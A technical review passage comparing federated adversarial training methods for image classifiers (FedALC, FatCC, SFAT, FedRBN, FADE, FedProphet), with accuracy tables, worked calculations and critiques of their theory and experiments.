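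FedALC's gains were small. With ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, it raised natural accuracy on MNIST from 83.84% to 85.62% and PGD accuracy from 39.96% to 40.43%. On CIFAR-10, Qiao and colleagues trained on only 1,000 images and reported only natural accuracy. With a parameter of 0.1, FedALC raised it from 40.07% (standard deviation 2.18 points) to 43.12% (1.40 points). With a parameter of 5, where the classes were almost even, FedALC's accuracy was slightly lower than FedAvg's. The benefit faded as the classes evened out, as expected if imbalance is the cause, but the differences are close to the noise.

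A month later, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published FatCC in *Logit Calibration and Feature Contrast for Robust Federated Learning on Non-IID Data*. It combines a stronger calibration with guidance from the global model. The calibration multiplies the output for each class by $\alpha(1-p)^{\beta}$, where p is that class's share of the batch. With their CIFAR-10 settings of α = 10 and β = 5, a class with a tenth of the batch gets a weight of 5.9 and a class with half of it gets 0.3.

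The guidance uses features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. Each client averages the features of its adversarial images class by class and sends the averages to the server, which averages them across clients. Each client then trains with a contrastive loss, which pulls an image's features towards the global average for its own class and away from the averages for other classes. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, and Qiao and colleagues divide it by a temperature of 0.07, which magnifies small differences. With one competing class, an image whose similarity is 0.8 to its own class and 0.7 to the other has a loss of 0.21, and swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 1.64.

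They tested FatCC with five clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, using ResNet-18 and a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images (natural / PGD-40, in per cent):

| Method | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 48.68 / 0.98 | 41.58 / 0.96 |
| Plain FAT | 27.34 / 21.10 | 23.94 / 19.42 |
| FedALC | 36.56 / 25.44 | 38.64 / 25.56 |
| FatCC | 45.54 / 28.36 | 43.10 / 27.20 |

FatCC improved natural accuracy by 19.16 points on non-IID data and 18.20 points on IID data. Skew lowered plain FAT's accuracy by only 3.40 points, so FatCC can't mainly be correcting class imbalance here. On MNIST, plain FAT had lower natural accuracy on IID data (60.24%) than on non-IID data (72.96%). These results suggest that the models had not trained for long enough on a tenth or a fifth of the usual data.

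The paper's own search over settings suggests another explanation. Raising α from 1 to 10 multiplies every class weight by ten and leaves the ratios between them unchanged. With β = 5 on CIFAR-10, this change alone raised natural accuracy from 18.94% to 43.10%. Larger outputs increase the effect of each training step, much as a higher learning rate would, and a badly undertrained model benefits from that whether or not its classes are balanced. A fair test of the calibration would give plain FAT the same increase in scale.

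Removing either component of FatCC lowered the results. Natural accuracy was 33.70% without the calibration and 35.40% without the contrastive loss, so the two seem to help about equally. Qiao and colleagues didn't compare FatCC with CalFAT or DBFAT.

The FatCC paper objects that CalFAT may violate privacy because it uses each client's class frequencies. This seems wrong, since a CalFAT client computes these frequencies from its own data, uses them only in its own loss, and sends the server only model weights. FatCC clients also send the average features for every class.

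More recent work from the same group uses distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs as well as from labels. DBFAT already does a form of this, with the global model as the teacher. Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues combined distillation with hybrid training in *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (2024), and the group then turned to a stronger teacher. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Mixture Knowledge Distillation for Adversarial Federated Learning* (2025), Qiao and five co-authors argue that calibration and feature sharing both make clients train from scratch, which is resource-intensive for large models. In centralised training, a robust teacher can improve both the natural and robust accuracy of a student, and they investigate whether this holds in federated training. A revised version, retitled *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated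 Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* (2025), reports that their framework, PM-AFL, significantly outperforms other methods while keeping communication efficient.

The objection about training from scratch applies to the published experiments but not to calibration itself, because the calibrated loss needs only class counts and can be added to the training of any classifier, including a pre-trained one. The group had already used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet for CIFAR-10 in FedALC.

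## The view that adversarial examples magnify the differences between clients

CalFAT and DBFAT start from the problem of uneven classes, which they say adversarial training makes worse. Zhu and colleagues focus on adversarial training itself. They argue that clients grow more different each time they generate adversarial examples, because each client attacks a model that its own data has already biased. Their method, Slack Federated Adversarial Training (SFAT), changes how the server averages the models and leaves the clients' training as it is.

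### How attacking a biased model adds to the bias

Shah and colleagues had already described a feedback loop between diverging models and diverging adversarial examples, but they attributed it to the number of local epochs. Zhu argues that the loop occurs no matter how short local training is, because a client attacks its images at every training step, and that it gets worse as the attack gets stronger.

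Adversarial attacks on two clients can push the same pixel at most 2ε apart, which is four brightness levels with ε = 2/255 and sixteen with ε = 8/255. Ordinary training adds no such difference.

This view would also explain why the damage comes late in training. Plain FAT's robust accuracy rises at first and then falls much more steeply than a centralised model's, and client drift grows over the same rounds. However, Zhu and colleagues call the idea a conjecture. They illustrate it with two clients that classify points on a plane, where attacking the local data biases a client's decision boundary further towards its own points.

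### Drift and the late fall against attack strength

If the conjecture is right, stronger attacks during training should produce more drift. Zhu and colleagues trained five clients on skewed SVHN data with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 4/255, and drift grew with the limit. They found the same on CIFAR-10.

They also measured how far robust accuracy had fallen by the end of training from its best point, using the same test attack for every model:

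| Dataset | Weakest training attack | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.33 points (2/255) | 11.16 points (4/255) | 13.06 points (8/255) |
| SVHN | 4.65 points (1/255) | 5.63 points (2/255) | 6.43 points (4/255) |

The trend is in the predicted direction on both datasets, but robust overfitting, which can also occur in centralised training, is likewise absent at small ε and dominant at large ε. Zhu's plots show a steeper fall for the federated model than for the centralised one, but the comparison across attack strengths covers only federated training. Some of the 6.73-point rise on CIFAR-10 is presumably due to adversarial training in general, and a centralised run at each ε would show how much.

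The drift measurements have a similar weakness. A stronger attack keeps the loss higher, which usually means larger gradients and longer steps. Clients would then move further from their average even if they all held similar data. The published figures come from skewed data, so they don't distinguish this effect from the one in the conjecture.

### How SFAT reweights the clients

One round of SFAT goes as follows:

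1. Each client does adversarial training as usual and records its loss on its own adversarial examples.
2. It sends the server its model and that one number.
3. The server multiplies each client's loss by the client's share of the data and sorts the results from smallest to largest.
4. The server multiplies the usual weight of the first $\hat K$ clients in that order by (1 + α)/(1 − α), rescales all the weights so that they add up to one, and averages the models.

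The slack α is a constant between 0 and 1, and $\hat K$ can be at most half the number of clients. With α = 0 the method is FedAvg. Otherwise, it gives less weight to the models of clients with high adversarial loss, on the assumption that those clients' own attacks have biased their models badly.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues used five clients, one of them favoured, and α = 1/6, which gives a weight ratio of 1.4. If the clients have equal amounts of data, the favoured client has a weight of 1.4/5.4 = 0.259 in the average and the others have 1/5.4 = 0.185 each, instead of 0.2. If the favoured client's loss is 1 and the others' losses are 2, 2, 2 and 3, this weighting lowers the average loss from 2.00 to 1.93.

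The justification is an inequality. Let $c_k$ be client k's average adversarial loss times its share of the data, and number the K clients in sorted order, so that $c_1$ is the smallest. Then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\;\ge\;(1+\alpha)\sum_{k\le\hat K}c_k+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k>\hat K}c_k$$

The left side is the ordinary objective of federated adversarial training. It equals the right side plus α times the difference between the unfavoured clients' total loss and the favoured clients' total loss. That difference can't be negative, because there are at least as many unfavoured clients as favoured ones and each contributes at least as much loss. So the right side is a lower bound on the ordinary objective, and a larger α or $\hat K$ lowers it further. In the example, the bound is 1.73 before the server rescales the weights.

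Minimising a lower bound is unusual, since the bound can fall while the quantity above it stays the same. Here the gap is limited, because the relaxation multiplies each client's weight by at least 1 − α. The original loss is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the relaxed loss. With α = 1/6, it is at most 20% higher.

Clients of different sizes cause another problem. Suppose one client has 1,000 images and a loss of 3, and another has 8,000 images and a loss of 1. The server sorts clients by loss times data share. The small client has the smaller product, so it comes first and gets the extra weight despite its higher loss. After rescaling, the average loss rises from 1.22 to 1.30, so it is no longer a lower bound on the original average. SFAT still seems to work in practice. With ten CIFAR-10 clients holding between 1,000 and 8,000 images each, it raised PGD-20 accuracy from 33.17% to 36.42%.

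### The convergence theorems

Zhu and colleagues prove two results about how quickly training on the relaxed objective converges. The first, for adversarial training without local steps, bounds the average squared gradient by the bound for ordinary adversarial training times a factor that depends on α. In the five-client example, this factor is 0.9. The smaller bound doesn't show that the problem has become easier, because 0.9 is also the sum of the weights before rescaling (0.2 × 7/6 + 0.8 × 5/6), and multiplying any loss by 0.9 makes its gradients smaller.

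The second theorem covers federated training with local steps:

$$D_T\le\frac{\kappa\,(4B+\lambda^2\gamma\,d_0)}{2\lambda\,(T+\gamma-1)}$$

$D_T$ is the expected difference between the relaxed loss after T rounds and its lowest possible value, and $d_0$ is the expected squared distance between the starting weights and the best ones. B grows with the noise in the clients' gradients, the differences between their best achievable losses, and the square of the number of local steps. The constants κ, λ and γ describe the shape of the loss, and γ also depends on the number of local steps. $D_T$ therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

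The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning its gradient never changes abruptly, and strongly convex, meaning it is bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Ding and colleagues add that adversarial loss is generally not smooth even where the ordinary loss is, because the worst change to an image can jump as the weights move. The theorem also doesn't settle whether SFAT converges faster than plain FAT, so the case for SFAT has to rest on experiments. Zhu and colleagues call the comparison indefinite because the slack can raise or lower B.

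### Accuracy with and without the slack

The main CIFAR-10 test used the same set-up as the earlier comparison with centralised training, with five skewed clients and ten local epochs. Zhu and colleagues repeated the runs and also tried SFAT with FedProx and SCAFFOLD, which limit ordinary drift. Each cell gives the mean for plain FAT and then for SFAT, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Natural | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
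|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.13, 63.36 | 32.56, 37.14 | 30.88, 33.39 | 29.17, 31.66 |
| FedProx | 59.95, 62.04 | 33.83, 36.64 | 31.65, 32.62 | 30.11, 31.83 |
| SCAFFOLD | 61.44, 63.16 | 34.08, 37.33 | 32.56, 34.82 | 31.03, 33.32 |

With FedAvg, SFAT gained 5.23 points of natural accuracy and 4.58 points under PGD-20, but only about 2.5 under the stricter attacks, CW and AutoAttack. Noise is unlikely to explain these gains, because the standard deviations for FedAvg were at most 0.70 points.

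SFAT's gain in natural accuracy shrank to 1.72 points with SCAFFOLD, whose own runs varied by about a point. Any good correction for drift might therefore recover much of the natural accuracy that SFAT recovers with FedAvg. The gains in robust accuracy held up better, at 3.25 points under PGD-20 and 2.29 under AutoAttack.

SFAT helped less elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, with 20 clients and a ResNet-18, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 12.23% to 12.45%. On SVHN it raised it from 66.59% to 68.89%, while natural accuracy stayed at about 91%. With 10 to 50 clients on CIFAR-10, PGD-20 accuracy rose by 1.44 to 2.99 points, with no steady trend as the number of clients increased.

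SFAT's advantage didn't depend on long local training. With a single local epoch on CIFAR-10, it raised natural accuracy from 57.61% to 64.85% and PGD-20 accuracy from 33.18% to 37.04%. This fits the claim that the bias builds up at every attack, not only over many epochs.

The clients' choice of loss mattered about as much as how the server weighted their models. MART, an adversarial training method that emphasises images the model gets wrong, reached 36.27% accuracy under PGD-20 with plain averaging, compared with 35.59% for standard adversarial training with SFAT. MART had lower natural accuracy, 56.29% against 62.34%. Combining MART with SFAT gave 58.41% natural accuracy and 38.90% PGD-20 accuracy, the best robust result of the group.

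### Does lower drift explain the gain?

If magnified differences are the problem, SFAT should work by reducing drift. It does reduce it, but drift and accuracy don't line up across methods:

| Method | Drift, round 10 | Drift, round 100 | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, plain FAT | 11.56 | 23.49 | 32.56% |
| FedAvg, SFAT | 12.21 | 21.86 | 37.14% |
| FedProx, plain FAT | 4.71 | 12.61 | 33.83% |
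| FedProx, SFAT | 5.89 | 10.81 | 36.64% |

FedProx nearly halved the final drift and gained 1.27 points of robust accuracy, while SFAT cut the final drift by only 7% but gained 4.58 points. Zhu and colleagues reply that the relevant measure is how much drift increases during training, since its overall level reflects the ordinary differences between clients.

Growth in drift explains the differences in robustness only up to a point. Drift grew by a factor of about 1.8 in both SFAT runs, 2.0 for plain FAT with FedAvg, and 2.7 for plain FAT with FedProx. This distinguishes SFAT from plain FAT, but plain FAT was slightly more robust with FedProx than with FedAvg, even though its drift grew more. SFAT probably does something useful besides limiting drift, or else distance between weights is a poor measure of the harm drift causes.

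### Reversing the weights

Zhu and colleagues also gave the client with the lowest loss less weight than the others, which turns the lower bound into an upper bound. Results on skewed CIFAR-10 data with five clients were:

| Weight ratio | Share of the lowest-loss client | Natural | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.130 | 40.47% | 23.19% |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | 50.45% | 26.62% |
| 1.0 (plain FAT) | 0.200 | 57.45% | 30.52% |
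| 1.2 | 0.231 | 62.26% | 33.31% |
| 1.4 | 0.259 | 63.44% | 33.99% |

Accuracy rises at every step as the weight on the lowest-loss client increases. Moving only 7% of the total weight away from one client lowered natural accuracy by 17 points. On SVHN, natural accuracy barely changed, but PGD-20 accuracy rose from 58.64% at a ratio of 0.6 to 73.12% at 1.4.

This is good evidence that the direction of the weighting matters, but weaker evidence about why. Perhaps low-loss clients have trained better models that round, and any average improves when it favours better models. Two findings count against such a general explanation. The same slack lowered accuracy in ordinary federated training, where there are no adversarial examples to magnify the differences between clients. FedSoftBetter, a reweighting method designed for ordinary federated learning, reached only 58.86% natural and 32.78% PGD-20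 accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely better than plain FAT.

### A test with 455 clients

Zhu and colleagues also tested SFAT on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs from the LEAF benchmarks, with 455 clients, and gave extra weight to two fifths of them. With FedAvg, SFAT raised natural accuracy over plain FAT from 57.62% to 58.50%, PGD-20 accuracy from 22.20% to 24.14%, and CW accuracy from 21.67% to 23.52%. Results with FedProx were almost identical, and plain FAT failed to converge with SCAFFOLD.

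The improvement is consistent, but the models perform poorly. LEAF's usual task for CelebA is to tell whether the person is smiling. If that was the task here, 57.62% is not much better than random guessing, and the test shows little about how SFAT would perform on a large network of clients when training succeeds.

### Low loss and low bias

SFAT depends on adversarial loss being a fair indicator of bias, but a client whose images are almost all trucks can reach a low loss by classifying nearly every image as a truck. In Chen and colleagues' one-epoch test, one client's model came close to this, recognising little besides trucks. SFAT might well give such a client extra weight.

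Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias can itself produce a small loss, and that a smaller loss doesn't always mean a smaller bias. They respond that the opposite rule did much worse. That supports low loss as the better of two simple rules, but a more direct measure might work better, such as testing each client's model on a small balanced set of images. The server would then need its own labelled data.

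### Fairness, privacy and tuning

Giving less weight to clients with a high loss may neglect those whose data is hardest. In 2019, Mehryar Mohri and co-authors proposed a method for ordinary federated learning that gives more weight to the clients with the highest loss, partly for fairness. The reversed-weight runs suggest that such a rule would lower overall accuracy in adversarial training on skewed data.

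Zhu and colleagues checked whether SFAT leaves some clients behind. In one CIFAR-10 run the extra weight moved among all five clients, and each received it about equally often, so no client lost influence for good. They also compared robust accuracy on each client's training data:

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain FAT | 59.35% | 65.97% | 75.96% | 77.12% | 80.37% |
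| CIFAR-10, SFAT | 60.05% | 66.57% | 77.17% | 78.79% | 83.23% |

Every client gained, but the best-served client gained most, so the spread between best and worst widened from 21.02 to 23.18 points. Elsewhere Zhu and colleagues report that spread as 32.40 points without SFAT and 32.23 with it, which doesn't match these figures. Their SVHN results look better. On images held back from training, the worst client's robust accuracy rose from 61.97% to 63.48% and the best client's from 72.96% to 73.65%, so the spread narrowed a little. Five clients are few for a test of fairness, and comparing clients in the CelebA run, which had 455, would have been more informative.

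The server also has to see each client's loss. Sending one extra number per round adds almost no communication, but it reveals how hard the client's data is to fit. This disclosure is hard to reconcile with secure aggregation, which lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. A dishonest client could also report a falsely low loss and raise its share of the average from 0.185 to 0.259.

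The slack α also needs tuning. Zhu and colleagues used a weight ratio of 1.4 for CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, 1.2 for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and 1.3 for CIFAR-100 with SCAFFOLD. Values of α above 1/6 could lower natural accuracy. They suggest starting with a small α and raising it until accuracy drops, which takes several full training runs, a requirement that Zizzo and colleagues had already found hard to avoid. Reducing the slack gradually during training gave 60.63% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 63.44% with a constant ratio of 1.4, perhaps because it removes the correction in the late rounds, when drift is largest.

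### Later theory and extensions

Ding and colleagues reached a similar view of the problem by a different route. They bound how far a client's gradient can point away from the average gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla R_i(\theta)-\nabla R(\theta)\rVert\le(2\rho L_z+6L)\,D_i$$

$R_i$ is client i's adversarial loss, R is the average over clients, ρ is the attack's limit, and L and $L_z$ are constants that describe how sharply the loss can change. $D_i$ measures how far the client's distribution of images is from everyone's, and how far the distribution of attacked images is from that of the originals. The bound grows with ρ, as Zhu's account would predict, but a larger upper bound on a difference doesn't prove that the difference itself has grown.

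In their bounds on the gap between training and test performance, SFAT divides the part due to differences between clients by a factor of 1.08 at Zhu's CIFAR-10 settings, which reduces that part by about 7%. In one version of the analysis, a separate term grows with the attack's strength, and reweighting clients doesn't affect it. On SVHN with 40 clients, the measured gap between training and test accuracy grew with the attack's strength and with skew, and SFAT reduced it when α was suitable. This is useful independent evidence that SFAT can narrow the gap, but a model can also have a small gap because it does poorly on both training and test data.

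Ding and colleagues also give a formula that would remove the need to tune α, setting it to one minus the ratio of the favoured clients' total loss to everyone else's. With five clients, one of them favoured, the formula gives α = 0.75 and a weight ratio of 7 when all the losses are equal. The favoured client would then get 64% of the weight in the average despite having the same loss as the others. Zhu found in experiments that values of α above 1/6 were risky. Ding and colleagues also propose weighting each client by how far its adversarial images have moved from the originals, but they didn't test this. As written, it gives the most weight to the clients whose images the attack has changed most, which is the reverse of what SFAT tries to do.

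*Pre-trained Model Guided Mixture Knowledge Distillation for Adversarial Federated Learning* tackles the same bias on the client's side. Its distillation framework, PM-AFL, penalises differences between each client's predictions on adversarial images and the global model's predictions on the unaltered ones. The penalty is similar to DBFAT's and doesn't require clients to report their losses.

In *Slack Federated Adversarial Training*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) extended their method and kept the same explanation of the accuracy loss. The new version, SFAT*, handles federations in which some clients do adversarial training and others do only ordinary training. It averages the models in a hierarchy instead of using a single ranking.

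## The view that clients' limited computing power is the main constraint

The explanations so far mostly assume that every client can do adversarial training. Many phones and sensors can't, because each training step takes many times the usual computation, and the networks that reach high accuracy need more memory than these devices have free. On this view, the main accuracy loss in a real federation comes from weak clients that skip adversarial training or train a smaller network.

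### What a round costs one client

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, put the computation needed for adversarial training at 3 to 10 times that of ordinary training. They also point to the energy it draws from battery-powered devices.

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to work out how much computation a single client does. The clients train VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In each round, a selected client takes 30 training steps on batches of 64 images, with ten PGD steps per batch. One forward pass, which computes the network's outputs for a batch, takes about 20 billion operations. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes twice as many, so the two together take about 60 billion.

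An ordinary training step needs one such pair of passes. Adversarial training needs eleven, ten to build the adversarial images and one to update the weights. On the A12, a phone chip that Tang and colleagues rate at 0.5 trillion operations a second, a round works out as follows:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of passes in 30 steps | 30 | 330 |
| Operations | 1.8 trillion | 19.9 trillion |
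| Time at the chip's rated speed | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |

Ten of 100 clients take part in each of 500 rounds, so a client takes part about 50 times. Over the whole run, the phone chip would spend about 33 minutes on adversarial training and 3 minutes on ordinary training. Real chips run below their rated speed, but the computation alone looks manageable for a network of this size.

Memory is the harder limit. Training VGG16 this way takes 302 MB, and the weakest clients have 60 MB. They can still train by swapping parts of the model and its intermediate results between memory and storage, but at least 242 MB must move for each forward and backward pass. At the 1.5 GB per second listed for the phone chip, that adds 53 seconds to the adversarial round and 5 seconds to the ordinary one. These are underestimates because they assume each byte moves only once and ignore software overhead. Tang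 and colleagues found that data access can take up most of the training time.

The 60 MB figure comes from a simulation in which Tang and colleagues left each device a random share of its memory, between 0 and 20%, to imitate other apps running at the same time. Based on their device list, about a third of the clients in the milder of their two settings would have room for all of VGG16. The shortage would be less severe if phones kept more memory free for training.

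Clients could train a smaller network instead, but this lowers accuracy, mostly natural accuracy. With plain federated adversarial training, a small network that needs a fifth of the memory reached 66.57% natural and 54.33% PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 79.74% and 56.76% for VGG16. On Caltech-256, a set of larger photographs in 256 classes, a small network reached 25.64% and 13.49%, against 46.56% and 19.76% for the larger ResNet34.

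The robust accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 look too high. VGG16 scored 55.01% under AutoAttack after federated training on skewed data, 11 points more than the much larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained on pooled data. The test may have been easier, so these figures are best compared only with one another.

### When most clients skip adversarial training

An earlier paper from the same group tested directly what weak clients do to robustness. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FADE*, split the data among 100 clients with the skew that Shah and colleagues used, and selected 30 clients per round. They compared a federation in which every client did adversarial training with one in which only 20% did and the rest trained normally (natural / PGD-10, in per cent):

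| Dataset | All clients adversarial | 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.73 / 33.27 | 74.77 / 19.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.39 / 66.93 | 83.83 / 48.61 |

Robust accuracy fell by 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, which supports the view that weak clients matter a great deal, but natural accuracy rose by 10 and 5 points. When every client does adversarial training on skewed data, both accuracies usually fall below those of centralised training, so a shortage of computing power can't explain that loss. The shortage reduces robustness further. *FADE* and *FedProphet* include no model trained on pooled data, so their losses are relative to full federated adversarial training and add to the gap between federated and centralised training.

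### Passing on robustness through batch normalisation

Hong and colleagues proposed that strong clients do the adversarial training and pass the resulting robustness to the weak ones. Their method, FedRBN (Federated Robust Batch-Normalization), uses a standard component of neural networks. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each value x inside the network:

$$\mathrm{BN}(x)=w\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon_0}}+b$$

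Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value over the training images, w and b are trained weights, and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Adversarial images look almost the same as the originals but shift these statistics. Suppose a value has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 on ordinary images, and mean 1.5 and the same standard deviation on adversarial ones. A value of 1.5 is then high by the ordinary statistics and average by the adversarial ones. Earlier work therefore kept two sets of statistics, one for each kind of image. Other work let each client keep its own statistics, since clients' images differ. A weak client that never makes adversarial images has no adversarial statistics of its own, and FedRBN estimates them from the strong clients:

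1. The server sends the shared weights to every client. Weak clients also receive estimated adversarial statistics.
2. A strong client trains on ordinary images with its ordinary statistics and on PGD images with its adversarial statistics, and updates both sets.
3. A weak client trains only on ordinary images but computes the loss twice, once with its ordinary statistics and once with the borrowed adversarial ones, which it keeps frozen.
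4. All clients return their weights and statistics.
5. The server averages the weights. For each weak client, it makes a new estimate of the adversarial statistics, a weighted average of the strong clients' values.

The weights in that average depend on how closely each strong client's ordinary statistics match the weak client's. The server measures the match by cosine similarity, divides it by 0.01 and applies a softmax, which turns the results into weights that add up to one. The closest match gets most of the weight even when the similarities are close. For example, two strong clients with similarities of 0.98 and 0.95 get weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The published formula also divides the average by the number of strong clients, which seems to be a mistake because the weights already add up to one.

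The second loss in step 3 is a calibration loss, which trains the shared weights to work with the borrowed statistics without running PGD. The setting λ controls the balance between the two losses, and its default of 0.5 weights them equally. Calibration doubles a weak client's computation, whereas adversarial training with seven PGD steps multiplies it by about eight.

### What FedRBN keeps

The tests used clients whose images differ in style. The Digits benchmark combines five sources of digit images, including MNIST and SVHN, across 50 clients. DomainNet has pictures in six styles, such as sketches and photographs, across 30 clients. About a fifth of the clients did adversarial training. They were either spread evenly over the sources or all in one (natural / robust under seven-step PGD, in per cent):

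| Clients that train adversarially | Plain FAT | FedRBN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, all 50 | 86.1 / 58.3 | 84.9 / 62.0 |
| Digits, 10 across all sources | 84.6 / 42.6 | 87.3 / 55.8 |
| Digits, the 10 with MNIST images | 84.1 / 38.4 | 86.5 / 58.5 |
| DomainNet, all 30 | 47.4 / 24.6 | 61.6 / 35.7 |
| DomainNet, 6 across all styles | 57.8 / 15.4 | 62.5 / 28.1 |
| DomainNet, the 5 with photographs | 57.9 / 10.7 | 63.9 / 26.4 |

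On Digits, plain FAT lost 15.7 points of robust accuracy when only a fifth of the clients trained adversarially, while FedRBN lost 6.2. FedRBN was also more accurate under AutoAttack, at 48.3% against 32.9%. Hong and colleagues report that FedRBN needs less than 33% of the computation of full adversarial training. That matches the version without calibration, which takes 30%, but the default version, with calibration, takes 39%.

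Calibration matters most when the strong clients' images are unlike the other clients', because borrowed statistics alone transfer poorly between styles. Without calibration, robust accuracy on Digits was 51.0% when the strong clients came from all five sources and 41.5% when they all had MNIST images. On DomainNet, it fell from 21.4% to 12.8% when all the strong clients had photographs. Hong and colleagues average robust accuracy over all clients, including the strong ones, so a weak client with unusual images may be less robust than the reported average.

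They also compared FedRBN with "free" adversarial training on every client, which saves computation by using each gradient both to strengthen the attack and to update the model. With about the same total computation on Digits, free training reached 63.6% natural and 47.1% robust accuracy, while FedRBN reached 86.2% and 56.1%. If this result generalises, it is better for a few clients to do full adversarial training than for every client to do a version that needs less computation.

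### Borrowed robustness under label skew

Hong and colleagues deliberately left out label skew, the kind of uneven data used in most of the other studies. Tang's group tested FedRBN under label skew twice while evaluating its own methods. In *FADE*, with 20% of clients training adversarially, FedRBN reached 86.80% natural and 53.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.71% and 57.28% when all clients trained adversarially. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy was 62.14% with FedRBN and 82.92% when all clients trained adversarially, and the FedRBN result varied by 6.45 points between runs.

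*FedProphet* reports a much larger accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, with PGD-20 accuracy of 42.88% for FedRBN and 56.76% for full adversarial training. On Caltech-256, FedRBN reached 78.38% natural accuracy but only 3.14% under PGD-20 and 0% under AutoAttack, so its model behaved much like an undefended one. Both comparisons come from a group with a competing method, and the networks and the share of strong clients differ. They still suggest that a few borrowed statistics can't make up for weights that most clients trained only on ordinary images.

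### Training one piece of the network at a time

*FADE* (Federated Adversarial Decoupled Learning) lets weak clients do real adversarial training on part of the network. Each client divides the network into modules, groups of neighbouring layers small enough for its memory, and a strong client can keep the whole network as one module. In each round:

1. The client picks one of its modules at random.
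2. It runs its images through the earlier layers to get the features that enter the module.
3. It attaches a single linear layer that predicts the class directly from the module's output, so the module has its own loss and doesn't need the later layers.
4. It runs PGD on the features instead of the pixels, and trains the module on the result.
5. The server averages each layer over the clients that trained it in that round.

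Each PGD step passes through only one module, which saves both computation and memory. Tang and colleagues report over 40% less memory with two modules and over 70% less with four, and 50% to 75% less computation. But their memory measure counts only the model's weights, and much of the memory used in training holds intermediate results. The first two layers of VGG16 have about 39,000 weights, or 0.15 MB, but the first module in *FedProphet*, made up of those two layers and a small output layer, needs 55.8 MB to train.

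Robust modules don't automatically make a robust network. A change to the pixels shifts the first module's output, so the second module must tolerate a shift of that size, and so on through the network. Tang and colleagues prove that the whole network is robust if the module after module m tolerates a shift of size

$$\epsilon_m\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\mu_m}\Big(g_m+\sqrt{g_m^2+2\,c_m\,\mu_m}\Big)$$

The quantity $c_m$ is the most an attack can raise module m's loss, $g_m$ is the size of the loss gradient at the module's output, and $\mu_m$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as that output moves in any direction. With $g_m$ = 0.1 and $c_m$ = 0.2, the next module must tolerate a shift of 1.12 in its input if $\mu_m$ = 0.5, but only 0.50 if $\mu_m$ = 2.

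The proof requires $\mu_m$ to be positive, and a linear layer doesn't guarantee this. Some changes to the features leave the layer's output the same, so the loss is flat in those directions and the bound becomes infinite. *FedProphet* fixes this by adding a penalty on the size of the features. In practice, small penalties barely changed robust accuracy and large ones disrupted training.

In *FADE*'s main CIFAR-10 test, 20% of clients trained the whole of VGG-11 and 80% trained one module at a time (natural / PGD-10, in per cent):

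| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| All clients train the whole network adversarially | 64.73 / 33.27 |
| 80% train one of two modules | 65.42 / 32.22 |
| 80% train one of three modules | 64.72 / 31.81 |
| 80% train one of four modules | 63.19 / 29.33 |
| 80% train without adversarial examples | 74.77 / 19.22 |

Using two modules reduces robustness by only about a point, and using four reduces it by about four points. This is far better than letting weak clients skip adversarial training. The test attack was the same ten-step PGD that the clients used in training, and the paper's main results include no AutoAttack figures. A stricter test would be useful because the method attacks features in the middle of the network.

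### FedProphet

*FedProphet* also splits the network but trains the modules in order. All clients train the first module until it stops improving, then freeze it and move on to the next. Splitting VGG16 into seven modules cuts memory use by 80%, to within 60 MB, including intermediate results.

Two additions keep accuracy up. First, a client with spare memory and speed trains some later modules along with the current one, as long as this takes no longer than the slowest client needs for one module. Second, the server adjusts the strength of the attack on the features by comparing the ratio of natural to robust accuracy with its value for the previous module. It strengthens the attack if the ratio is more than 5% higher and weakens it if the ratio is more than 5% lower. For example, if the previous module ended at 75% natural and 50% robust accuracy, its ratio was 1.5. If the current accuracies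 are 78% and 48%, the ratio is 1.63, so the server strengthens the attack.

Tang and colleagues tested a balanced mix of devices and an unbalanced one with more weak devices (natural / PGD-20, in per cent):

| Setting | Full FAT | FedProphet | FedProphet, one module per client | Speed-up over full FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, balanced | 79.74 / 56.76 | 77.79 / 59.22 | 71.66 / 57.18 | 2.4 times |
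| CIFAR-10, unbalanced | 79.74 / 56.76 | 76.47 / 59.51 | 71.66 / 57.18 | 1.9 times |
| Caltech-256, balanced | 46.56 / 19.76 | 45.04 / 19.74 | 14.67 / 7.93 | 10.8 times |
| Caltech-256, unbalanced | 46.56 / 19.76 | 43.39 / 14.93 | 14.67 / 7.93 | 7.7 times |

FedProphet stays within about three points of full adversarial training in every setting except the last, where it loses almost five points of robustness. It relies on stronger clients to train more than one module at a time. When none do, as in a federation of only weak devices, natural accuracy on Caltech-256 falls to 14.67%. The speed-ups cover computation and data access but not communication, and each of the seven modules can take up to 500 rounds, while full training takes 500 in total.

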